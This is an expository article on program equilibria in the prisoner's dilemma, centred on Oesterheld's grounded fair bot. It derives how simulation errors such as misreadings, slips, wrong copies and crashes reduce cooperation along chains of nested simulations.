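# How errors build up when cooperative programs simulate each other

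## Cooperating by simulating the opponent

In game theory, a program game is one in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read or run the other before it outputs a move. The idea dates from the 1980s. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that program games could model AI agents with open source code, smart contracts and institutions with transparent rules. The best-known result about program games is that programs can cooperate where, on the standard analysis, players who choose their moves directly would not. One way for programs to cooperate is for each to simulate the other and copy what it does. The simulated program may be running a simulation of its own, so the final move can depend on a long chain of simulations. A mistake anywhere in the chain could spoil that move,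 and how badly depends on how the chain works when nothing goes wrong.

### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

The situation in question is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs:

| Payoff to the first player | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
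|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| First player defects | 4 | 1 |

Oesterheld gave an easy way to remember the payoffs in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Cooperating adds 3 to the other player's payoff, and defecting adds 1 to one's own. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

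Programs change this because a program's move can depend on the other program. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz coined the term for a set of submitted programs where no player gains by switching to another program. Preston McAfee had already studied this kind of game in an unpublished 1984 article, as had J. V. Howard in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

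All four arrived at the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Cooper and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the switcher earns at most 1, so nobody gains by switching. Howard imagined a tournament in which five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, which always defect, each play every other entrant once. With the payoffs above, each CliqueBot would score 17 points and each DefectBot 9.

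A program that compares its opponent with itself needs some way to refer to its own text, and Howard printed a 37-line BASIC program that does this. Howard also saw a weakness in the approach. If someone adds a few spaces to one line of the listing and adjusts the program to match, the new program recognises its own copies just as well but doesn't recognise the original, so the two defect on each other. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of two programmers, one of whom writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both had the same thing in mind, but their programs defect because the texts differ, and each gets a payoff of 1.

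So two people who want to cooperate this way must agree beforehand on every character of their programs. That may be feasible if they can talk first, but it is a lot to ask of people who write long programs independently, perhaps years apart. The players care about how the other program behaves, and comparing texts is a poor test of that. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) study programs that look for a proof that the opponent cooperates. The other approach is to run the opponent and see what it does.

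### Why "run it and copy it" never finishes

Howard also considered running the opponent's program, but dropped the idea within a paragraph because two programs that do this can simulate each other forever. Suppose players A and B both submit the simplest such program, which runs the opponent's program and copies its move. A's program runs B's program with A's as input, B's program then runs A's, and so on. Each run waits for a result from the run inside it, so no run ever finishes and neither program outputs a move.

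A faster computer would not help, and neither would a time limit, at least when a program meets a copy of itself. Howard describes a program that simulates its opponent for at most N steps, copies the result if there is one, and defects if there isn't. Suppose two copies of this program meet and one could finish by copying a result after t steps. It would have to simulate the other copy's t steps and then take at least one more, so it would take more than t steps, which is a contradiction. Both copies therefore reach the limit and defect.

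The problem also appears if we ignore running time and ask only which outcomes fit the rule. The cooperation probability, c, is the chance that a program's real move is to cooperate. If both programs copy each other, the rule requires only that c = c, which is true for every value of c. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore both fit the rule, and nothing in either program determines which one happens.

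### The grounded fair bot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this with one extra instruction. The program, here called the grounded fair bot, works like this:

- With probability ε, cooperate without running anything.
- Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its opponent, and return whatever move comes out.

The grounding probability, ε, is normally small. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, implements the whole bot in five lines of Python. When two of these bots meet, the equation for c becomes c = ε + (1−ε)c, and for any ε above zero its only solution is c = 1. The extra instruction therefore ends the loop and makes mutual cooperation the outcome.

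In Oesterheld's 2022 note, each program receives a string of random bits, its seed, which determines all its random choices. With ε = 1/8, the bot can cooperate without running a simulation whenever its first three bits are all 0. Each nested run must get a fresh seed. If the bot passed its own seed to the program it simulates, and that program were the same bot, the simulated bot would read the same three bits and start another simulation, and so on without end.

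Now for a run in detail. Let ε be 0.1, and let each run draw a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperate outright if the number is below 0.1. Both players have submitted the bot. Player A's real move might come about as follows:

1. A's bot draws 0.62, which is too high, so it starts a simulation of B's bot.
2. The simulated B draws 0.35 and starts a simulation of A's bot.
3. The simulated A draws 0.88 and starts another simulation of B's bot.
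4. This innermost B draws 0.04. It cooperates outright.
5. The simulated A from step 3 receives "cooperate" and returns it. The simulated B from step 2 does the same, and A's real move is to cooperate.

This run has a depth of three, where depth (written n) is the number of nested simulations before a program cooperates outright. B's real move comes from a separate run with its own draws. If the first of those draws is 0.07, B cooperates at depth zero.

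A depth of thirty would have taken more computing time but ended the same way. The run at the bottom cooperates outright, and every run above it returns the move it received, so without errors no run defects at any depth. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that a clever compiler could therefore skip the nested calls. It could draw a depth at random, start with "cooperate", and apply that many functions that each return their input unchanged.

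### How deep the chain runs

The draws in the example had to come out "simulate" three times and then "cooperate", which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. By the same reasoning, the probability of a depth of exactly n is

ε(1−ε)ⁿ

The depth of a run follows a geometric distribution, like the number of times a biased coin lands tails before its first heads. The chance that a run reaches depth n or beyond is (1−ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

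For the mean depth M, look at the first draw. With probability ε the depth is zero. With probability 1−ε there is one simulation, and from there the situation is exactly what it was at the start. So M = (1−ε)(1+M), which gives

M = (1−ε)/ε

The mean depth is 9 at ε = 0.1 and 99 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, about half of all runs stop at depth 6 or earlier, but 35% reach depth 10 and roughly one in 24 reaches depth 30.

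The two players don't need to use the same ε, and only one of them needs a positive ε. Suppose A submits the plain "run it and copy it" program, which amounts to ε = 0, and B submits the bot with ε = 0.1. The chain can then stop only at B's turns. It still stops with probability 1 and ends in cooperation, but the mean depth doubles to 18 counted from B's real run and is 19 counted from A's.

### Why defecting does not pay

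So far two grounded fair bots cooperate. For this to be an equilibrium, neither player may gain by submitting something else. Suppose B's owner considers a replacement that cooperates with probability p when it faces A's bot. The replacement gets the same kind of input in a simulation as in the real game, namely the code of A's bot and a random seed. It therefore has no way to cooperate in simulations and defect for real, and p is the same in both. (If the replacement never halts, Oesterheld's 2022 note substitutes a default move, such as defection.)

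A's bot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the replacement, so

c = ε + (1−ε)p

B's owner receives 3 whenever A's bot cooperates, and 1 more whenever the replacement defects. The expected payoff is 3c + (1−p), or 1 + 3c − p. Putting in the expression for c gives

1 + 3ε + (2−3ε)p

When the slope 2−3ε is positive, cooperating more often raises the payoff of B's owner, so the best choice is p = 1, which earns 3. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects earns 1.30 and one that cooperates half the time earns 2.15. At ε = 2/3, the slope is zero and every value of p earns 3. Above 2/3, the bot cooperates outright so often that always defecting earns the most. At ε = 0.8, DefectBot would earn 3.40.

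Cooperating therefore pays as long as ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same bound in a slightly more general form in Proposition 6 of the 2022 note, where the players may use different grounding probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, both between 0 and 2/3, with at least one above zero. The upper limit applies to each bot separately because a bot's grounding probability determines whether the other player has an incentive to defect. Only one of the probabilities must be positive because a single grounded program is enough to end the chain of simulations.

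The limit of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. If cooperating added b to the opponent's payoff and defecting still added 1 to one's own, the same steps would give a limit of 1 − 1/b. In Howard's original table, b = 2, so the limit is 1/2.

Within the allowed range, the choice of ε is a trade between running time and what the bot gives away to a program that always defects:

| Grounding probability ε | Mean depth | Runs that reach depth 10 | DefectBot's payoff against the bot | The bot's payoff against DefectBot |
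|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 90% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 60% | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 35% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 3.00 | 0.33 |

If simulations are cheap and never go wrong, the top row looks best. It is also the row with by far the longest chains.

Unlike CliqueBots, two grounded fair bots can cooperate even if their source code differs in spacing, wording or programming language. But a CliqueBot defects against any program that isn't a CliqueBot, and the grounded fair bot copies that defection with probability 1−ε.

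CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, is a more awkward case. The grounded fair bot cooperates with it and earns 3, when defecting would have earned 4. Filan called this "pretty sad". Oesterheld was less sure, because a strategic player might pick a program at random from a list that begins with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the one before it. Defecting on CooperateBot could be a serious mistake against such a player, since what looks like the real game might be a simulation run by a program further down the list. This argument seems right for opponents designed with strategy in mind, but it is much less convincing for the inanimate objects that Filan was worried about. Oesterheld agreed that a program able to exploit CooperateBot while still cooperating with itself would be desirable.

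### Tit for tat inside a single move

In his 2018 paper, Oesterheld compares the bot to tit for tat, a strategy for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and Howard recounts that it won almost all of them.

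The chain of simulations closely resembles tit for tat when read from the bottom up. The innermost program has no earlier move to copy, so it cooperates, as tit for tat does in round one. Each program above it copies the move from the round before. The real move is the last round, so the depth-three run above corresponds to a repeated game of four rounds. Cooper and colleagues describe the bot as the simulation of a repeated game whose length follows a geometric distribution. After every round, the game stops with probability ε and continues with probability 1−ε.

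The payoffs match too. Suppose DefectBot plays against tit for tat in such a repeated game, and only the final round counts. With probability ε the first round is also the last, and DefectBot earns 4 because tit for tat cooperates in the first round. Otherwise it earns 1. Its average is 4ε + (1−ε), or 1 + 3ε, the same as it earned against the grounded fair bot. The condition that ε be at most 2/3 means that the repeated game must continue with probability at least 1/3. This is the usual requirement for cooperation in repeated games, that another round be likely enough for the threat of retaliation to deter defection. Howard notes that in a game repeated a fixed number of times, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium, while an uncertain number of rounds allows cooperation.

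Oesterheld's 2018 paper extends the construction from tit for tat to other strategies and from the prisoner's dilemma to other two-player games. It proves that the resulting programs inherit properties of those strategies, such as how far an opponent can get ahead. For example, DefectBot outscores tit for tat by 4 points in the first round and ties every round after that. The first round counts with probability ε, so DefectBot's expected lead over the grounded fair bot is 4ε, or 0.4 points when ε is 0.1.

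In this construction, the strategy can depend only on the opponent's last move. This rules out, in Filan's example, win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own previous move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. The grounded fair bot can't play this strategy because it has no record of its own previous move. Cooper and colleagues later designed programs that look back over several rounds.

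## What counts as an error, and when errors are independent

In the depth-three run above, one mistake could have changed the real move. If the simulated A in step 3 had received "cooperate" but recorded "defect", every program above it would have correctly copied the defection.

The false defection rate, α, is the chance that, in a single simulation, the simulator reads "defect" when the simulated program cooperates. The false cooperation rate, β, is the chance that it reads "cooperate" when the simulated program defects. If α and β are equal, their common value is the symmetric error rate, δ.

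Suppose the simulated program cooperates with probability p. The simulator then reads "cooperate" with probability (1−α)p + β(1−p), which is the same as

β + (1−α−β)p

The factor 1−α−β is the fidelity, λ, the share of any difference between opponents' cooperation rates that remains after one simulation. With α and β both at 0.05, λ is 0.9, and the simulator reads "cooperate" 95% of the time for CooperateBot and 5% of the time for DefectBot. When λ is zero, it reads "cooperate" equally often for both, so there is no point in simulating.

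### Four kinds of error

A misreading happens when the simulated program produces its move correctly but the simulator records the other one. Suppose the opponent is a language model that answers "I won't defect", and the simulator searches the answer for the word "defect" and so records a defection. This mistake affects only cooperative answers, so it raises α but doesn't change β. *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2011) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's machine receives the opposite of the opponent's move with a fixed probability, so α and β are equal.

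A program slips when its rules select one move but it plays the other, for instance because a memory fault flips the bit that stores the move. Ioannou calls this an implementation error and compares it to game theorist Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand". If a simulated program slips, the programs above it receive the wrong move, just as they would after a misreading. The real program can also slip, so a run of depth n has n chances of a misreading and n+1 chances of a slip. A slip can therefore spoil even a run of depth zero.

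In a repeated game, the difference between slips and misreadings matters more. Ioannou's example is Contrite Tit-for-Tat, which plays tit for tat but accepts the opponent's retaliation after it defects by accident. This repairs its own slips but not its misreadings, because a player that wrongly sees a defection retaliates without knowing that it has made an error. The grounded fair bot doesn't remember its own moves, so it can't repair either kind of error.

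A simulator may also run a wrong copy of the opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs to play each other, then rewrite them over ten rounds. Before each rewrite, a model could read the program that its opponent had used in the previous round. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, one of the resulting programs tried out each of its possible moves and simulated the opponent's reply. But the model had written the simulated opponent into the program, based on the previous round's code. The program received the opponent's current code as an input and never used it. If the opponent had changed in the meantime, the program was simulating a player that no longer existed. (The printed code also seems to give the simulated opponent the two coins in the wrong order, so the copy may have been wrong about the old program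 as well.)

A wrong copy does no harm if it behaves like the original. The harm depends on how often the wrong copy cooperates (r in the table below).

Finally, a simulation can crash, which leaves the simulator without a move to copy, so it must use a default move. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in software built on language models, describes a typical case. The program requires the model's answer in a fixed format, but the answer lacks a required part, so the code that reads it fails.

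| Error | Chance of the error | α | β | Fidelity λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading, equally likely for both moves | m | m | m | 1−2m |
| Slip, equally likely for both moves | s | s | s | 1−2s |
| Wrong copy, which cooperates with probability r | w | w(1−r) | wr | 1−w |
| Crash, default is to defect | k | k | 0 | 1−k |
| Crash, default is to cooperate | k | 0 | k | 1−k |

If symmetric misreadings and crashes happen at the same rate, the misreadings reduce fidelity twice as much. A misreading always gives the wrong answer, while the default move after a crash is sometimes right by chance.

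A default helps only if the simulator notices that something went wrong. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) counts 108 "silent errors" among the bug reports it examined. In these cases, the software seemed to run normally and gave a fluent answer or took a plausible action, but the result was wrong and no warning appeared. Misreadings and wrong copies will often be silent too, and no default can help when they are.

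### Choosing the default move

Crashes reduce fidelity by the same amount whichever default the simulator uses. The default only determines whether they count as false defections or false cooperations, but this makes a large difference for the grounded fair bot.

Suppose each simulation crashes with probability k, and a bot cooperates by default when its simulation crashes. Two grounded fair bots still cooperate every time, because each cooperates whether its simulation crashes or correctly shows the other cooperating. The crashes effectively raise the grounding probability from ε to ε + (1−ε)k. If ε and k are both 0.1, the bot behaves as if ε were 0.19. DefectBot then earns 1.57 against it instead of 1.30, but cooperating still earns more than defecting because 0.19 is well below the limit of 2/3.

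If a program defects by default when it crashes, DefectBot gains nothing from crashes. But a crash anywhere in the chain also makes the real move a defection, whatever happened further down. With the same numbers, two grounded fair bots cooperate only about 53% of the time.

Cooperating by default, which this seems to favour, is safe only if the opponent can't cause the crash. Suppose A's bot stops any simulation that runs longer than five seconds and then cooperates, while the game allows each real program ten seconds. B's owner can submit a program that waits six seconds and then defects. A's bot will cooperate every time, and B's owner will earn 4.

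Tournament organisers usually penalise the player whose code failed. In the tournaments of *CATArena* (2025), where programs written by AI agents play each other, a program that causes an error folds its hand in poker and concedes the game in chess or Gomoku. The tournament that Filan entered disqualified programs that ran for too long. A simulator, unlike an organiser, may be unable to determine whose fault a failure was. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggested fallback strategies to a language model, including the cautious "Defect if unsure".

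A time limit meant to guard against slow opponents can also cut off a long chain of simulations. Suppose each grounded fair bot has time for 30 nested simulations and defects if it runs out. The real bot started its simulation first, so it runs out of time first. This happens in 3.8% of runs at ε = 0.1 and in 73% at ε = 0.01. No fixed value of α describes this error, because its probability depends on the depth of the run.

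### When the simulation is right

An error is a difference between what the simulator records and what the opponent's actual program would do when running as intended. A simulation that returns "defect" may be correct, as it is when the opponent is a CliqueBot, even if the simulator's owner hoped for cooperation.

From one result, though, the simulator can't tell a hostile program from a cooperative one that it misread. Nor can it tell whether an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time is faulty or greedy. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how tolerant a program should be in that case. The grounded fair bot doesn't depend on the answer, because it copies defections in proportion to how often they occur. At ε = 0.1, an owner whose program cooperates 95% of the time instead of 100% loses 0.085 points, whether the drop is deliberate or accidental.

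Randomness is easy to mistake for error. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to simulate a robot. "Pure-strategy simulation" reveals the move the robot will play, while "mixed-strategy simulation" reveals only the probability of each move. In rock-paper-scissors against a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3, a player using pure-strategy simulation wins every game, but mixed-strategy simulation is useless. Kovařík and colleagues argue that predicting the actual move is often unrealistic, since the robot may use a source of randomness that the simulator can't predict.

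The grounded fair bot gets less information than either. It runs the opponent once with a fresh seed, so the simulated move and the real move are separate draws from the same probabilities. In the interview, Filan described this as being able to sample from the distribution of what the opponent does without knowing what it will actually do. Against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time, the two moves differ in 9.5% of games even if every simulation is perfect.

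Counting these mismatches as errors would make fidelity zero for any opponent that truly randomises. In this example, the simulation shows a defection 5% of the time when the opponent's real move is to cooperate, so α would be 0.05. It shows cooperation 95% of the time when the real move is to defect, so β would be 0.95, and fidelity would be 1 − 0.05 − 0.95 = 0. That would be absurd, because the argument that a program gains nothing by defecting depends only on the opponent's probability of cooperating, which a fresh draw reflects correctly.

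The right comparison is therefore with what the same program would do given the same input and the same random seed. In the model used by Cooper and colleagues, a program is deterministic once its random numbers are fixed, so a faithful simulation must match exactly and slips can't occur. A program that slips just as often in reality as in simulation is a borderline case, since an outsider could say it is randomising. Its slips count as errors here because the owner didn't intend them and because they damage cooperation just as misreadings do.

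Other kinds of prediction should be judged against the player's actual move. Kovařík and colleagues mention "espionage" games, in which one player can pay for an unreliable signal of the other's actual move. A wrong signal is an error in the ordinary sense. But only one player is predicting, so errors can't build up along a chain.

### Fresh errors and shared causes

The values of α and β describe one simulation. How errors build up over a whole chain also depends on whether errors at different levels are independent, meaning that an error at one level doesn't change the chance of an error at any other level.

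Suppose two grounded fair bots have ε = 0.01, so the mean depth is 99, and the simulators misread 1% of results in either direction. Two misreadings cancel out, because the second turns the defection caused by the first back into cooperation. The bot that actually moves therefore cooperates whenever the run contains an even number of misreadings.

If the errors are independent, a run contains about one misreading on average, and roughly half of all runs contain at least one. The cooperation probability c falls to about 0.67 (the next section derives the formula).

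Suppose instead that, with probability q = 0.01, a single cause flips the result at every level of a run, and that all other runs are free of errors. Each simulation still goes wrong 1% of the time, and the average number of misreadings per run is the same as before. But all the misreadings occur in 1% of the runs, and the other 99% end in cooperation.

Even an affected run ends in cooperation if its depth is even. The probability of an even depth is

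ε + ε(1−ε)² + ε(1−ε)⁴ + … = 1/(2−ε)

and so

c = 1 − q + q/(2−ε)

When q and ε are both 0.01, c is about 0.995. The loss is less than q/2 for every positive ε, so making the chains ten or a hundred times longer hardly changes it.

The limit of q/2 is an average over runs of different depths. The loss would be q if every run had the same odd depth, and zero if every run had the same even depth. The loss also depends on the kind of error. If the shared cause makes every simulation return "defect" instead of flipping its result, an affected run ends in cooperation only when the real program cooperates outright, and the loss is q(1−ε). But the loss can't exceed q for any shared cause that doesn't affect the other runs.

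A flawed copy of the opponent's program can cause many related errors, because the grounded fair bot passes that copy down the chain and every later simulation of the opponent uses it. The bot will probably also use it in the next game. With a 1% chance of a flawed copy, most pairs then have no trouble and a few fail to cooperate almost every time they meet, rather than each pair failing in 1% of its games.

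Systematic bias works in a similar way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models to judge from a program's code whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent, and the models were significantly less accurate when the program used randomness. The grounded fair bot uses randomness, so a simulator that relied on such a model's judgement might misjudge the bot for the same reason at every level.

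Sampling noise is a better example of a fresh error. A language model that picks its words at random makes new random choices on each call, so one unlucky answer doesn't make the next one worse. Hardware faults can be fresh or shared. A stray particle that flips one bit affects one result, while a failing memory chip may affect every simulation on the machine. Reusing a random seed can turn fresh noise into a shared error, since all the levels may then make the same unlucky draw. Storing results to save time, as Cooper and colleagues propose for programs that need the same simulation more than once, can also create shared errors, because every program that looks up a wrong result gets the same wrong answer.

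Many real cases will lie in between. *DAR* (2026) reports tests of how well language models reason about rules, using three harnesses (the software that lets a model take actions). The open models failed in 3.6% of trials with one harness, 11.8% with another and 27.8% with the third, mostly because they exceeded a ten-minute limit. Suppose a simulator picks one of these harnesses at random and uses it for the whole chain, with failures otherwise independent. On average, a simulation fails 14.4% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the next simulation also fails rises to about 21%, because the simulator is more likely to have picked the worst harness.

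## How cooperation falls with depth

In a run that reaches depth 100, the simulators have a hundred chances to misread a result. The published papers on the grounded fair bot assume that simulations never go wrong, so the formulas below for noisy simulation are derived here by adding errors to Oesterheld's definition. They assume that errors at different levels are independent and, until the variants near the end, that α and β are the same at every level.

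### Chains of a fixed depth

Start with runs that all have the same depth. Let cₙ be the chance that a program cooperates when it has n nested simulations below it. The innermost program cooperates outright, so c₀ = 1. Every other program simulates one that cooperates with probability cₙ₋₁, and the formula for a single simulation then gives

cₙ = β + λcₙ₋₁

With α and β both at 0.01, λ is 0.98. The program cooperates with probability 0.99 at depth one, 0.9802 at depth two and about 0.9706 at depth three. Each level lowers this probability slightly less than the one before, because a misreading sometimes turns a mistaken defection back into cooperation.

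The equation is easy to solve once we describe the errors differently. Suppose that with probability α+β a simulator discards its result and picks a move at random, choosing "cooperate" with probability β/(α+β). With the remaining probability, λ, it reads the result correctly. This simulator still turns "cooperate" into "defect" with probability α and "defect" into "cooperate" with probability β, as before.

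In a run of depth n, the chance that no simulator throws its result away is λⁿ, and then the real program cooperates. Otherwise, the real move depends only on the outermost level at which a simulator threw its result away, and nothing below that level matters. So

cₙ = λⁿ + (1−λⁿ) × β/(α+β)

As n grows, cₙ falls towards a floor of β/(α+β), and each further level multiplies the remaining distance to the floor by λ. When both kinds of error have the same probability δ, the floor is ½ and cₙ = ½ + ½(1−2δ)ⁿ.

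The next table keeps the false defection rate at 1% and varies the false cooperation rate:

| Depth n | α = 0.01, β = 0 | α = 0.01, β = 0.01 | α = 0.01, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For the first ten levels or so, the three columns are nearly the same. A false cooperation requires a defection to misread, and short chains contain few defections, so the loss at depth n is close to αn whatever β is. By depth 100, the level of cooperation depends mostly on β.

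The floor depends on the ratio of α to β, not on their size. Making every simulation ten times more accurate does not change the floor, but the chain then takes about ten times as many levels to get near it. Greater accuracy therefore slows the fall in cooperation, but only perfect accuracy prevents it in a chain of unlimited length.

The same formula appears in the textbook chapter *Discrete-time Markov chains* for any process that jumps at random between two states, where each jump depends only on the current state. The chapter applies it to a virus with N strains that mutates in each generation with probability a, each time into one of the other strains at random. The chance that generation n has the original strain is

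1/N + (1−1/N)(1 − aN/(N−1))ⁿ

The same calculation applies to a game in which the players want to match each other on one of N moves and a misreading is equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones. With five moves and a 1% error rate, the first simulation still lowers the probability of the original move by one percentage point, but with greater depth the probability now falls toward 1/5. At depth 100 it is 43%, compared with 57% in a game with two moves, because a second error is less likely to undo the first when there are more moves.

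### A bit sent through noisy channels

Engineers met this problem long before anyone wrote a grounded fair bot. In communication theory, a binary symmetric channel carries one bit, a 0 or a 1, and flips it with a fixed probability p. A problem set from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, asks students to connect n such channels in a row, so that the output of each is the input of the next. They must show that the whole row behaves like a single channel with error probability

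½(1 − (1−2p)ⁿ)

This is 1 − cₙ with δ written as p. "Cooperate" is the bit that enters at the bottom, and each simulation is one channel.

Students must also show that the information passing through the row tends to zero as n grows, unless p is 0 or 1. A channel that always flips the bit loses no information, since the receiver can flip it back. With a 1% error rate, a row of 10 channels can carry about 0.56 bits per use, and a row of 100 only about 0.013. Someone who saw the move at the top of a chain of 100 simulations would learn almost nothing about the move at the bottom.

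The EPFL result assumes that nothing processes the signal between channels. This is true of the grounded fair bot, which returns whatever it reads, but not of every program that simulates another. A program that did more than copy could lose less of the signal.

The parallel is misleading in one respect, because a communications engineer wants the receiver to find out which bit the sender chose, while the innermost grounded fair bot always sends the same bit. A chain where α is 0.02 and β is zero carries as much information as a chain where α is zero and β is 0.02, since they are mirror images. But at depth 100, two grounded fair bots cooperate 13% of the time in the first chain and every time in the second.

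Silverman (1955), in *On binary channels and their cascades*, analysed rows of channels whose two error rates may differ. Among channels of equal capacity in one of the families he examined, the symmetric channel has the smallest chance of error and performs best in a row, unless the capacity is small, in which case a channel that makes only one kind of error is better. Comparing channels of equal capacity is right when the messages are unknown, but for two grounded fair bots, the direction of the errors matters more than the capacity. Information matters again when the opponent may really be defecting, because a simulator that always reads "cooperate" can't deter defection.

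### Chains of random depth

With real grounded fair bots the depth varies from run to run, so the cooperation probability c is an average of the values cₙ, weighted by how often each depth occurs. There is no need to add up the series. With probability ε the bot cooperates outright. Otherwise it reads a simulation of another bot in the same position, which cooperates with probability c. So

c = ε + (1−ε)(β + λc)

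and solving for c gives

c = [ε + (1−ε)β] / [ε + (1−ε)(α+β)]

At each level of the chain, starting with the real program, the program either cooperates outright (grounding), runs a simulation and discards the result, or runs a simulation and reads it correctly. In the third case, its move depends on the next level down, where the same three outcomes are possible. If grounding comes before any discarded result, the real program cooperates. If a discarded result comes first, the real program cooperates only with the probability given by the floor.

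With δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, grounding comes first in 85% of runs. In the other 15% the real move is a coin flip, so c is 0.924. With ε at 0.01, grounding comes first in only 34% of runs and c drops to 0.668. The table shows c for other symmetric error rates:

| Grounding probability ε | Mean depth | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.667 | 0.524 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.917 | 0.668 | 0.546 |
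| 0.1 | 9 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.763 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.955 |

Whenever ε and δ are equal and small, c is about 2/3.

The formula is simpler when written as a loss. With M for the mean depth, (1−ε)/ε, the loss of cooperation is

1 − c = αM / (1 + (α+β)M)

For small errors the denominator is close to 1, so the loss is approximately α times the mean depth. The exact loss is never larger than this estimate. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is 9% and the exact loss is 7.6%. At ε = 0.01 and the same δ, the estimate is useless, giving 99% when the exact loss is 33%. The estimate stops working when (α+β)M gets close to 1. At exactly 1, grounding and noise are equally likely to come first, and cooperation has fallen halfway to the floor. With δ = 0.01, this happens at an ε of about 0.02.

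Random depth reduces cooperation less than a fixed depth with the same mean. If every run had a depth of exactly 99, the bots would cooperate 57% of the time instead of 67%. At ε = 0.01, half of all runs stop at depth 68 or earlier, and these short runs keep a good deal of cooperation. The very long runs that bring the mean depth back up lose little more, because cooperation is already close to 50% at depth 200 and can't fall much further by depth 400.

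Repeated games have an exact counterpart. The text *Direct reciprocity* describes strategies by two numbers: the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the opponent defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0). Generous tit for tat is (1, ε), so it forgives a defection with probability ε. A generous player can toss its coin before looking at the opponent's move, then cooperate regardless with probability ε and otherwise copy that move.

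These are the grounded fair bot's instructions. If two generous players misread each other's moves at rates α and β in a game that never ends, their long-run rate of cooperation satisfies the same equation as c. With a generosity of 0.1 and 1% misreadings, it is also 0.924. Without noise, the only benefit of grounding is that it ends the chain, but with noise it also acts as forgiveness, because mistakes further down the chain can't affect a program that cooperates outright.

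Two other strategies listed in *direct reciprocity* show how much the floor matters. The "Generous Reciprocator", (0.9, 0.3), fails to return cooperation 10% of the time and forgives 30% of defections, which is equivalent to α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. The "Suspicious Reciprocator", (0.7, 0.1), fails to return cooperation 30% of the time and forgives 10% of defections, equivalent to α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Both have a fidelity of 0.6, so when two players use the same strategy, the effect of their opening moves fades equally fast in either case. But two generous reciprocators settle at 75% cooperation and two suspicious ones at 25%.

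### Which limit comes first

Nothing so far settles whether a nearly perfect simulator gives nearly perfect cooperation. The answer depends on what else is small.

If ε is fixed and the error rates shrink, αM shrinks too, and the cooperation rate c approaches 1. If ε shrinks instead, with any fixed symmetric error rate, the mean depth M grows without limit. Almost every chain of simulations then contains an error, and c approaches 1/2. If the only errors are false defections, c = 1/(1+αM), which falls to 0 as ε shrinks. For example, with α = 0.01 and β = 0, two bots cooperate 92% of the time at ε = 0.1, 50% at ε = 0.01 and 9% at ε = 0.001.

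If ε and δ shrink together, the result depends on their ratio. Let δ be r times ε. As both go to zero, c approaches

(1+r) / (1+2r)

The limit is 0.92 when δ is a tenth of ε and 0.52 when δ is ten times ε. It can take any value between 1/2 and 1, depending on the ratio of δ to ε.

This happens because the rule of the plain "run it and copy it" program fits every value of c, so even a slight influence determines where two such programs end up. Grounding pushes them towards cooperation, while misreadings push them towards the floor. When both effects are small, the outcome depends only on their relative size.

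In the error-free theory, the only drawback of a small ε is a longer running time, and a small ε sometimes helps. Cooper and colleagues prove their general results for bots that look back over several rounds assuming a "sufficiently small" ε, which makes a program less likely to miss an opponent's deviation. With noise, cooperation is most fragile when ε is small. It would be a mistake to apply the theory's advice about small ε to real simulators without first comparing ε with the error rate.

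In the podcast interview, Filan wanted programs that fail to "fail not so badly, rather than fail really badly", but didn't know of a good way to formalize this. Oesterheld agreed that a slight and harmless deviation should still leave both players with a decent outcome, but thought the details would depend on the game.

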